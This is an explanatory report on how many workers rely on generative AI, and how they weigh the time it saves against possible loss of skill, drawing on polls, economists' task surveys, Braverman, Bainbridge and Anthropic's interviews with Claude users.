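# Relying on generative AI for daily work: how workers weigh productivity against loss of skill

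## What it means to rely on generative AI at work, and how many people do

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or analysis on request, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Its heaviest users at work are knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information through tasks such as writing, analysing, coding, advising and making decisions. Many of them now use it for part of their daily work and report that it saves them time, but some of these same people worry that relying on it may be weakening their skills.

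A lawyer in Israel uses AI to save time reviewing contracts, but wonders, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The lawyer was one of 80,508 users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries whom the company interviewed for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. A version of Claude conducted the interviews over one week, asking a fixed list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to each answer. Everyone who took part already used Claude and chose to respond, so the interviews can't show how common the lawyer's worry is among workers at large. They are better evidence that the same person often feels both hope and worry about AI.

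### The terms

Relying on AI means using it regularly to produce work, to the point where the worker would be slower or less able without it. A lawyer who uses AI to review contracts relies on it if the reviews would be slower or worse in a week when the tool was down. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI, and unaided skill is how well the same person does it without AI. The two can move in opposite directions. The lawyer might catch more bad clauses than before with AI, but fewer without it. Time savings are the extra hours the lawyer would have needed to produce the same reviews without AI, and they can be large whatever happens to unaided skill.

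How the lawyer uses AI also matters. Augmentation means working with AI on the task, as when the lawyer reads the contract and checks their own notes against the AI's list of risks. If the lawyer instead uploads the contract and forwards the AI's output, they have handed the task over, which is called automation. Ownership of the work means feeling that the finished review is one's own and being willing to answer for it when the client finds a mistake.

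Deskilling is the general word for loss of skill, and it covers three processes that call for different evidence. The lawyer fears skill atrophy, in which a person's unaided skill declines for lack of practice. In never-skilling, a newcomer doesn't acquire the skill in the first place. For example, a trainee who gets an AI summary of every contract from the first week may never learn to read one closely. Deskilling can also remove skilled work from a job without reducing the worker's ability. If the firm sends all contract review to software and leaves its lawyers to chase signatures, their job no longer includes the skilled task, though they can still do it. Testing experienced lawyers without AI would detect atrophy, but it would miss both the trainee's lack of skill and the change to the job.

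### How many people use it

The polling company Gallup has asked US employees since 2023 how often they use AI in their role. In August 2026, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup, 2026). The earlier figures below come from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*, Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most* (2025), Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

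| Gallup survey of US employees | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 21% | 11% | – |
| Mid-2024 | 27% | 12% | 4% |
| Mid-2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In two years the share of employees who use AI at all roughly doubled, and the share who use it every day quadrupled. Since February 2026 occasional users have stayed at a little over a fifth of the workforce, so the net growth has been in frequent use. Reliance implies regular use, so the two right-hand columns are a closer measure of it than the 53%, although a person can use a chatbot every morning for trivial tasks without relying on it.

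AI use varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries that Gallup tracks, 8% to 17% did. A year earlier, a Gallup survey of 23,068 employees found that a third of those in retail used AI at least a few times a year, compared with three quarters in technology. Use also rises with seniority, as Axios noted.

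Fortune (2026) described a fairly typical daily user in finance: Andrea Tanzi, a 28-year-old investment banker at Bank of America, who uses AI to digest documents and data sets that would otherwise take him several hours to review. In the technology industry, Gallup found that the share of employees using AI daily rose from 31% in late 2025 to 44% in August 2026, although the Fortune article, published in January, had reported signs that adoption might be levelling off.

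### Why the polls disagree

A survey for the third quarter of 2026 by the broadcaster CNBC and its polling partner SurveyMonkey (2026) found daily use nearly twice as high as Gallup did. Three in ten workers said they used AI every day (21% several times a day and 8% once a day), 34% said they used it less often, and 37% said they never used it.

Part of the gap may come from who the two pollsters asked. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, limits the poll to adults who work for an organisation, and weights the answers to match official population figures for characteristics such as age, education and region. SurveyMonkey doesn't explain in its summary how it found its respondents. If they were volunteers who often answer surveys online, they would probably be more comfortable with software than the average worker.

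The wording of the questions may also contribute to the gap. SurveyMonkey reports two answers for daily use, and someone who would tell Gallup "a few times a week" might choose "once a day" when it is the more modest of the two. Both polls also refer to AI in general, so respondents have to decide whether an automatic summary at the top of a search page counts. Without more detail on SurveyMonkey's sample, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap each cause explains, and Gallup's figure is the safer estimate of the overall level of use.

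The SurveyMonkey poll shows how daily users differ from weekly ones. Most people in both groups use AI to look things up (64% of daily users and 57% of weekly users). But 47% of daily users create documents and reports with it, against 26% of weekly users, and the gap is similar for analysing data. Only 6% of all users said they turn to AI first for a task, while 58% said they try to work it out themselves beforehand. SurveyMonkey takes this as a sign that workers are not overreliant, but the evidence is weak because people are describing their own habits, and someone who tries a task alone first may still be unable to finish it without AI.

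The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 run by a group of economists, uses a narrower question. Respondents see a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Gallup's figure for that last quarter was 52%, and the difference is about what one would expect if some of its respondents counted other kinds of AI or tools they use only twice a year. The RPS also draws on an online panel of volunteers, so recruiting online does not by itself produce high figures.

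The RPS also measures the share of work hours in which people use generative AI. *Does generative AI save time at work?* (The FRED Blog, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week, and the tools assisted 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The 6.3% is about two and a half hours in a forty-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. Most of the growth seems to have come from new users, because the economists' own figures show that average weekly hours per user at work have been flat since November 2024. Those figures give little support to the blog's conclusion that existing users are using the tools more heavily.

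Surveys of firms give different numbers from surveys of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares a Census Bureau estimate that 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the RPS figure of 41% of workers. The Census figure gives a shop with three staff the same weight as a bank, and workers can use a chatbot without their employer knowing. Worker surveys are better suited to questions about individual skill.

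### Use task by task

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, went further and used the RPS to find out which parts of a job people do with AI. The US Labor Department sponsors a database of occupations, O*NET, that lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, far too many to put to anyone in a survey. The economists narrowed the list in steps:

1. Respondents type in their job title and pick the occupation that matches it. About 4% of workers find no match, and the economists drop them.
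2. Respondents then see the ten activities that matter most in that occupation, going by O*NET's importance ratings.
3. They tick the ones they actually perform, 4.7 on average.
4. Those who use generative AI for their job tick the activities that it regularly helps them with.

A task's adoption rate is the number of people who use AI for it divided by the number who perform it. An occupation's rate is the share of its workers who use AI for their job. The results cover nearly 14,000 workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

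The economists call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%. Adoption is lower for individual tasks. Two in five tasks have adoption rates above 20%, fewer than 3% are above half, and none reaches 70%. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the economists' plain-language summary, explains that in the occupations with the most users, nearly everyone uses AI, but for different parts of the work. This is how 81% of computer programmers can use AI even though no single task has a rate near that.

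The tasks for which workers most often use AI all involve handling information. Reading documents to gather technical information ranks first at 61%, just ahead of preparing research reports, followed by designing computer systems and analysing data for trends. Half of those who research laws and precedents use AI for it. Nobody in the sample reported using AI to drive a truck or collect a specimen from a patient. By occupation, use is highest among computer scientists (87%) and information security analysts (85%). Public relations specialists and chief executives are both at about 80%, and animal caretakers are at 5%.

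Shallow adoption means that people with the same job title, doing the same tasks, often differ in whether they use AI at all. Some use it for nearly everything they can, while others hardly use it. The task a person is doing accounts for only 11% of the variation in use, and adding age, sex, race and education brings that to 13%. Accounting for each person's individual tendency to use AI across all tasks raises the figure to 44%.

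Bick and colleagues think that much of this comes from learning. Working out how to use the tools takes effort the first time, and a person who has made that effort for one task finds the next one easier. They tested the idea in three ways:

- Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs. Keen people may simply have started sooner, so this test is the weakest.
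- To get around that problem, the economists predicted each worker's AI use on other tasks from how everyone else who does those tasks behaves. A rise of ten percentage points in use on a worker's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question.
- The same method applied to life outside work showed that people whose job tasks lend themselves to AI are also more likely to use it at home.

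The last two tests assume that, within a broad occupational group, AI enthusiasts do not tend to choose the jobs whose tasks best suit AI. This assumption may be wrong. When the economists compared only people in the same detailed occupation, too little variation remained for a reliable estimate.

Employers are another possible explanation, since a "personal tendency" in these data includes the effect of whatever the person's workplace allows or encourages. In Gallup's polling, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the team's use of AI are 1.7 times as likely to be frequent users. If the learning account is even partly right, though, each person's reliance grows from one task to the next, such as from meeting notes to reports and then to analysis. A profession's adoption rate would then be a poor guide to how much any one member relies on AI.

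### What exposure scores and chat logs miss

Before surveys like this existed, researchers mostly used exposure scores, which predict how much AI could affect a job. One widely used set rates each task by whether a model as capable as GPT-4 could at least double a worker's productivity on it. Bick and colleagues compared six scores with actual AI use. The best explained 53% of the variation in use across occupations, and the worst explained less than 1%. Even good scores explain only about 8% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI.

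The prediction errors follow a pattern. One of the better scores predicts that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 17% do. For receptionists, the figures are 54% and 8%. Clerical jobs often involve confidential records and fixed procedures, which the economists suspect keep workers from using the tools. Special education teachers use AI more than predicted, at 71% against 39%, perhaps because they have more freedom in how they work. Some of the surprising figures are uncertain. Construction equipment operators come out at 61%, but the economists include any occupation with at least twenty respondents, and in a group of twenty, chance alone could move the result by twenty points either way.

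OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all released counts of chat conversations sorted by O*NET task. These counts seem more direct than the survey because they are based on what people typed. But they differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the survey, and no two of the four sources have a correlation above 0.4.

One reason is arithmetic. The number of chats about a task is the product of three quantities:

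chats = (how common the task is) × (share of its workers who use AI for it) × (chats needed each time)

OpenAI measures use by counting messages in its logs, so a task that takes ten messages will look ten times as important as one that takes a single prompt, even if the two tasks are equally common and 40% of workers use AI for each. The logs also leave out people who never use a chatbot, so they are not enough on their own to calculate an adoption rate.

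The chats are also hard to sort by task, because O*NET describes work by its purpose, and whoever classifies a chat sees the text but usually not the person's occupation. A lawyer who pastes in a clause and asks for tighter wording is drafting a legal document in O*NET's terms, but the chat looks like editing to a classifier. As a result, "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15% of OpenAI's chats, although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten largest tasks make up between 46% and 61% of use in the three companies' logs, compared with 22% in the survey.

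The logs are still informative about basic activities. Kemp reported that the most common uses among Gallup's AI users were writing and editing (51%) and search or research (49%), while 16% used the tools for coding assistance. The survey by Bick and colleagues covers only ten tasks per occupation, and people may not notice AI built into other software, so they treat their overall adoption figures as a lower bound.

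### Outside the United States

The best comparison between countries comes from *Mind the Gap*, for which Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked the same question of about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% used generative AI for their job, which matches the RPS figure for that quarter even though a different company supplied the respondents. The average for the six European countries was 32%, with the United Kingdom highest at 36.3% and Italy lowest at 25.6%.

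The difference in time spent using AI is larger. American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using it, roughly double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy. The gap in adoption also widened between mid-2025 and early 2026, as the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

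A higher international figure includes use at home as well as at work. *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD* (Mingas, 2026) reports that 41.1% of employed people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used generative AI in 2025. In the seven-country survey, use outside work was about 1.5 times as common as use for work.

Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and the make-up of the workforce account for a little over half of the gap between Europe and the United States. Together with differences in whether employers encourage their staff to use AI, they account for nearly all of it. The economists do not claim that encouragement is the cause. Firms may instead promote the tools because their staff already like them.

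## Three views of the exchange of skill for output

A person who hands part of a job to AI gets the output sooner but gives up some practice. Some people think this is a good exchange because the output is worth more than the skill. Others expect the loss of skill to outweigh the gain in output, though perhaps not for years. Still others think there is no general answer, because the same tool can either replace practice or improve it.

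### The output is worth the lost skill

The case for making the exchange has four premises:

1. A skill at work is valuable mainly for what it lets a person produce.
2. With AI, people can produce work that is at least as good in less time.
3. They can spend the time they save on work where they add more, or on something else they value.
4. AI will still be available when they need it, or else they will be able to relearn the skill.

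If all four hold, a worker who lets the skill go is better off.

Some of the bluntest statements of this case come from software engineers. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer admitted that their skills were atrophying but thought they could get them back, adding, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another objected to the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will return to how it was before AI. A third had always thought they enjoyed writing code, but discovered that they enjoyed the result instead. These people work for the company that makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous, so their statements illustrate the view but are weak evidence for it.

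Under the third premise, people can spend the freed time on something other than more output. The Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI* starts from Aristotle's view that contemplation is the highest human activity but that the need to make a living keeps most people from it. If AI takes over the lesser mental chores, a researcher who used to spend hours hunting for sources can spend them thinking about what the sources mean.

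History also seems to favour the exchange. An essay on AI in The Baffler quotes Plato's story of a king who complained that writing would make learners forgetful. The king was probably right, since few people today can recite a long poem from memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back. The typewriter similarly eroded fine handwriting. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, but newer languages do it for them. One of the Anthropic engineers was glad to have learned such low-level operations but no longer cared about performing them. Another noted that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory in the process.

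Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, defends the exchange with reservations. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, he calls the worry about lost skill "far from fanciful". But he also points out how little anyone can do alone. In a passage that Bownds (2025) reproduces in *The Age of De-Skilling*, he recalls the classic example that no one person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and many others, each of whom relies on the rest.

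The pencil shows that a person can do without a skill as long as somebody else has it. If AI takes over a task from everyone in a profession, there may be nobody left who has the skill. In *Preserving the Bottom Rung*, the economist Scott Wallsten worries about a future in which people don't challenge AI's answers "simply because nobody remembers how".

### How far the calculator comparison holds

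The pocket calculator is the favourite precedent. When it spread in the mid-1970s, critics warned that it would ruin arithmetic. Smith and Kabir, summarising the later research for Workshift in 2026, report that students with steady access to calculators generally used a wider range of problem-solving methods, but that their mental arithmetic suffered if they got calculators before learning the basics. The article names no studies, so readers cannot tell how large either effect was.

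*Repaying the inheritance* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes how schools handled calculators. Pupils learn arithmetic by hand and take their early tests without a calculator. They start using one when they know enough to recognise a wrong answer. The calculator is therefore an odd precedent for letting a skill go, because schools kept teaching arithmetic and only reduced the drudgery.

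The commentary gives three reasons why AI is a harder case:

- A calculator is right about arithmetic. A language model can be confidently wrong about whether a contract clause is enforceable, and only someone who knows the law will notice.
- A pupil with a calculator still has to work out that the problem calls for subtraction. AI makes that choice as part of the answer, and the user may not realise that there was a choice to make.
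- A calculator saves a few seconds of arithmetic, while a language model can save someone from writing an entire essay or memo. The temptation to skip the work is correspondingly greater.

In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares AI's reliability with that of a spreadsheet, which could pass on a bad input but "did not invent arithmetic". If people have to check what AI produces, they still need the knowledge it is supposed to replace, and checking uses up some of the time they saved, occasionally all of it.

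How much this matters depends on the task. The Anthropic engineers mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check, or work where mistakes would do little harm. When AI turns a table into a chart, anyone can check the chart against the table, so comparing AI to a calculator is fair. A contract review is harder to check because nothing on the page shows that a clause is missing. Better models will make fewer mistakes, which weakens the first of the three reasons. The other two get stronger, because a more capable system makes more of the choices and does more of the work.

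People who start by handing AI only calculator-like tasks may hand over more as their habits change. One engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, which they first used only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes they mostly knew, and now for their daily commute, trusting that the app has considered every option.

### The loss will cost more than the gain

The oldest argument against the exchange is about who gets to do the thinking. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that employers take skill out of jobs on purpose. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day received a drawing and decided how to cut the metal. For work on a lathe alone, Taylor counted twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool. Beginning in 1880,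 he spent 26 years running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a kind of slide rule that gave the best settings for each step, and from then on his machinists had to follow instructions. Braverman found three principles in this:

1. Management collects what workers know and turns it into rules, so that the work no longer depends on their skill.
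2. Management does the planning, and workers only carry out the plan. Braverman called this "the separation of conception from execution".
3. Management uses its monopoly on the knowledge to control each step of the work and how long it takes.

Employers gain when workers only follow instructions, because those workers can't set their own pace and cost less. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

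Braverman thought employers would divide mental work in the same way, and he already saw this happening in offices. In the first computer departments, one person usually designed a system and wrote the program. Employers later separated the two jobs and gave much of the programming to coders, who needed only a few months of training. Below them were the keypunch operators, who typed data onto cards. They learned the job in a week or two and rarely got promoted out of it. One bank brought in electronic bookkeeping machines and within eighteen months cut its bookkeeping staff from 600 to 150, while its data-processing staff grew to 122.

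This is deskilling in the sense of removing skilled tasks from a job, though the bank's former bookkeepers could presumably still keep books. Braverman also described how a whole trade can lose its skill. Restaurants replaced cooking with frozen meals, cooks became scarce, and owners then cited the shortage as a reason to buy more.

Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* treats Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* as the starting point for any critical study of AI at work, and parts of the book fit well. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that learned the methods of a firm's best customer service agents and suggested them to the other agents, much as Taylor's slide rule put machinists' knowledge into a tool that others could use.

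Coding agents seem to reverse Taylor's arrangement by leaving the planning to the worker and the execution to the machine. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Not everyone considers this a promotion for the worker. In *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, Newport discusses a developer who keeps five coding agents running, instructing each in turn and checking its work. Anthropic's percentages also come from people who use the tool themselves, and they don't show how many planners a firm will want to keep.

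Braverman's account better describes what employers can do than what must happen. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, review more than sixty years of research on computers at work and find examples of both deskilling and upskilling. In a paper mill that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, automation gave production workers control over more of the process, and they took on some of their managers' functions.

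### The operator who no longer practises

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was concerned with a problem that would exist even with the best of employers. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper of five pages, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Her central argument goes like this:

1. Engineers automate what they can, and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.
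2. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than running the plant on a normal day.
3. Operators keep their skill by using it, and they used to get that practice on normal days.
4. Automation takes the normal days away.

The operator is therefore worst prepared when the need is greatest. Bainbridge thought this was true of both hand skills and knowledge. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. People also recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching can't replace that experience.

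Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is hard to see how the operator could judge which of its decisions to accept.

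*AI and the ironies of automation* applies this to people who check the output of language models. Anthropic calls the same difficulty a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade with heavy use. One engineer worried more about this supervision problem than about being unable to do the work alone.

Much of Bainbridge's concern was with emergencies in control rooms, and she thought that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Office workers have more time than plant operators to deal with a mistake. A lawyer who doubts a clause can look it up or ask a colleague. But no alarm goes off when a clause is bad, as it does when a plant is failing, so whether the lawyer notices the mistake depends on what they know.

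Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or training them on simulators. Some of the Anthropic engineers similarly solve an occasional problem without Claude to keep up their skills. This practice takes time, which reduces the productivity gain. Bainbridge's last irony was that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

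### Borrowed expertise

Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026) makes the same argument about the whole knowledge economy.

One view is that AI is most valuable to people who know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one. Today's senior workers learned this before generative AI existed, by working through hard cases on their own and being corrected. Junior workers can now skip much of that effort, and some studies suggest that firms using AI are hiring fewer of them. When today's experts retire, the gains that depend on their judgement will be lost unless others replace them.

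No single firm has much reason to prevent this loss of skill. Suppose that two junior analysts write equally good memos, one with AI and the other without. The firm sees that the second analyst was slower, but not that she may be learning skills that will help her spot a flawed argument ten years from now. Each firm also saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but if they all do so, there will be no experienced people to recruit. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) develops an economic model with the same trade-off, in which automating entry-level tasks raises productivity immediately but can slow growth later, because younger workers pick up less of the knowledge that people learn only on the job.

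If this is right, it undermines the idea that people will simply move up to more valuable work. The economist David Autor has argued that AI may devalue routine knowledge work while high-level judgement remains essential. Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* agrees that judgement is essential, but argues that people develop it by struggling with routine work, so handing that work to AI could weaken their judgement too.

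The Brookings commentary answers two objections. One is that the least experienced workers often gained the most in productivity trials, which suggests that AI is not a tool for experts. The professor replies that those trials mostly tested work where a good answer already exists and the hard part is finding it. In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities did worse than those who worked without it.

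The other objection is that AI could be a patient private tutor for everyone and could train experts faster than the old way did. The professor accepts that this is possible but says that students ask for solutions rather than hints, and would switch to a competitor if a chatbot refused. The evidence is one teacher's experience. It may be typical, but it includes no counts and concerns students, whose reasons for wanting a quick answer differ from those of employees.

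The argument has other weak points. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes that there is a productivity boom. The argument also assumes that AI will still need expert direction in twenty years, and that it is of little help in creating new knowledge, which is no longer true in some fields.

One of the professor's examples could also support the exchange. Early programmers had so little memory and processing power that they had to invent clever algorithms. Cheap hardware removed that need, and most programmers no longer think that way. The professor sees this as the loss of a source of innovation, but a defender of the exchange would point out that the programs work, and that people who still need the old craft, such as graphics programmers, have kept it.

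### The manner of use decides

An analyst can ask AI to write a memo, or write the memo and ask AI what is wrong with it. Only the second approach gives the analyst practice in writing memos. People learn a skill by attempting the work and finding out where they went wrong. AI can do the attempting for them, or it can supply more examples, explanations and criticism than any colleague has time for. If both uses are realistic, the loss of skill depends on how people use AI, and no general verdict on exchanging skill for output will be correct.

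In the Anthropic interviews, one engineer who used to read through every setting of a new tool now asks AI how to use it, and so lacks the expertise colleagues could once count on. Another said they learned faster because they could test ideas more quickly. A senior engineer mainly used Claude when they already knew what the answer should look like, and thought someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving.

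Crowston and Bolici try to predict which way a given system will go. They divide the use of a language model into steps. The worker decides whether to use it, writes a prompt, judges the result, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Expertise can make a difference at each step, unless the system leaves no room for it. This leads to three possible outcomes:

- *No effect.* Skill matters as much as it did before, although the work may go faster.
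- *Levelling.* The gap between novices and experts shrinks. The authors expect this where the prompt is ready-made, the result is easy to judge and there is little to edit. The customer service assistant is an example, because it takes its prompt from the customer's chat.
- *Multiplier.* The gap grows. This is likely where workers write their own prompts and have to judge and rework what comes back.

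The model is useful for thinking about system design, but it has two limitations. Crowston and Bolici found no study in which better prompting and evaluation gave experienced workers an advantage, so an important part of the multiplier effect was still a guess. They also count levelling as deskilling, although a novice who performs like an expert with AI has not lost ability and may be learning. Levelling shows that the job no longer requires the skill, which gives employers a reason to stop paying for it or teaching it. Crowston and Bolici recognize this danger and ask who will solve new problems if no experts are left.

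Joseph Antoun, a consultant, goes further and rejects the choice between deskilling and upskilling as "a false binary". In *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026), a brief for the EU-funded Digital Skills & Jobs Platform, he argues that both happen at once in the same job. When AI drafts a company's financial reports and flags unusual figures, the finance staff get less practice at drafting and checking, and more at interpreting the results and advising managers. Developers write less code and spend more time setting standards and checking that the software is secure.

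This plausibly happens to some people, but the brief is less convincing about whether it will happen to most, since an employer can also respond to the freed time by cutting staff. Antoun doesn't say what a junior developer's job will be once AI writes the simple code. That is a large gap, because it is hard to check someone else's code for security flaws if you have written little yourself.

There is also some arithmetic that careful use can't get around. Crowston and Bolici borrow a rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law. Even if the AI's part of the work takes no time at all,

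greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work handed over)

Someone who hands over 10% of a job to AI can become at most 11% faster, and to work twice as fast they have to hand over half. Saving a lot of time therefore means giving up a lot of practice, but how much skill they lose depends on which tasks they hand over. They would lose very little by handing over formatting, but could lose a lot by handing over the work of figuring out what the client needs.

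People who hold this view mostly want to change how organisations use AI. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* quotes several of them. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, wants companies to design their systems around skill development from the start. Janet Rafner and Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University want companies to track their employees' abilities the way some already track carbon emissions. Crowston would make a few skills non-negotiable, such as verifying a calculation and writing clearly, because people have to be able to account for what they do.

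This assumes that someone will choose the better way of using AI and stick to it. A worker with a deadline has a reason to take the finished answer, and their manager has a reason to let them. Brookings expects the market to keep supplying tools that give answers, because they are more profitable than tools that make people struggle. If most people end up using AI that way, the existence of a better way will make little practical difference.

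### Where the views divide

The disagreement comes down to seven questions. Most are about facts, but the last three also depend on what people value.

1. What do workers say they gain, and what do they fear losing? It is easy to find an engineer who doesn't miss the old way of working and another who does. That leaves open how common each of them is.
2. How much time and output do the tools add, after subtracting the time people spend on checking and corrections? If the answer is very little, even a small loss of skill could make the exchange a bad one.
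3. Do people who practise with AI learn the skill? The Brookings argument depends on the answer being mostly no. Those who think the manner of use decides expect it to differ between people who ask for answers and people who ask for explanations.
4. Do skilled workers lose ability they already had, and how quickly can they get it back? Bainbridge expected skills to decline without use. The engineer who is content to let them go is betting that they will return.
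5. Does unaided skill still matter as the tools improve? This is partly a forecast of how often AI will fail and whether people will be able to tell. It is also a judgement about how much a profession should pay to keep a skill that it may rarely need.
6. Who receives the gain, and who bears the loss? The factual part concerns pay, working hours and jobs. The moral part is whether a benefit to firms and senior staff today can justify a loss to people who are just starting their careers.
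7. Which tasks do workers keep, and does the work still feel like their own? Anyone who values a skill only for its output will see this as a minor matter. One of the Anthropic engineers had been programming for 25 years and counted feeling competent at it as a core part of their professional satisfaction, which extra output does not obviously replace.

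## What workers say they gain and what they fear losing

People who use AI talk about the time it saves far more often than about losing skills. But when pollsters ask directly about loss of skill, large majorities often say it worries them. Most of this difference comes from how pollsters ask and whom they ask.

### The interviews with Claude users

Anthropic held its 80,508 interviews in December 2025 and published the results in March 2026, after Anthropic had tested the AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals. It invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and people answered in 70 languages. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a transcript of one session, the interviewer introduces itself as an AI from Anthropic and says the conversation will take 10 to 15 minutes. The results rest mainly on three questions:

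1. "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"
2. Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?
3. Could AI develop in ways that go against the vision, or against what the person values?

Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they described their lives outside work. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

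Anthropic also used Claude to sort the answers, instructing it to read each transcript and assign labels. Each person got one label for what they most wanted and one for each fear they raised, with an average of 2.3 fears. The largest group, 19%, wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do better work, and 11% mainly wanted free time. When the interviewer asked whether AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes, most often citing faster work.

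Other classifiers searched the whole of each interview for five benefits, each paired with a matching harm. They also recorded whether people had seen the effect or only expected it. One pair was emotional support and dependence. The other four have more to do with work:

| Benefit or harm | Mentioned it | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% | 1% |
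| Learning | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | 9% |
| Economic displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |

Illusory productivity is time people save and then lose, because they have to check the AI's work or because their employer now expects more. Cognitive atrophy is broader than skill atrophy. It includes people who feel their own thinking getting worse, but also never-skilling, where students let AI do the assignment and so never learn the material.

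Anthropic notes that people were usually more likely to have experienced the benefits than the harms. Time was an exception, because nearly everyone who complained of illusory productivity had experienced it, while about a quarter of those who mentioned saving time still only expected to. Of those who worried about atrophy, 46% had seen it in themselves or someone else. This includes both the American who said "I don't think as much as I used to" and a teacher describing atrophy in a class, so the share of people who reported losing ability themselves is at most 8%, and probably lower.

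### Hope and fear in the same person

Fear of losing ability is common among people who also think AI helps them learn. Across the five pairs, Anthropic found that people mentioned a benefit together with its matching harm between 1.6 and 3 times as often as chance would predict. If mentions of learning and atrophy were unrelated, about 6% of people would mention both (17% of 33%). Even at the bottom of Anthropic's range, 9% would have mentioned both, slightly more than half of everyone who worried about atrophy.

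Some of this overlap may come from talkativeness, because people who talk more mention more of everything, so any two topics will tend to turn up in the same interviews. Anthropic replies that if the interview format were responsible, the overlap should be about the same for every pair, but it is nearly twice as strong for emotional support as for economic effects. This shows that the subject matters, but talkativeness could still account for part of the overlap in every pair. Comparing mismatched topics, such as learning and job loss, would help show how much.

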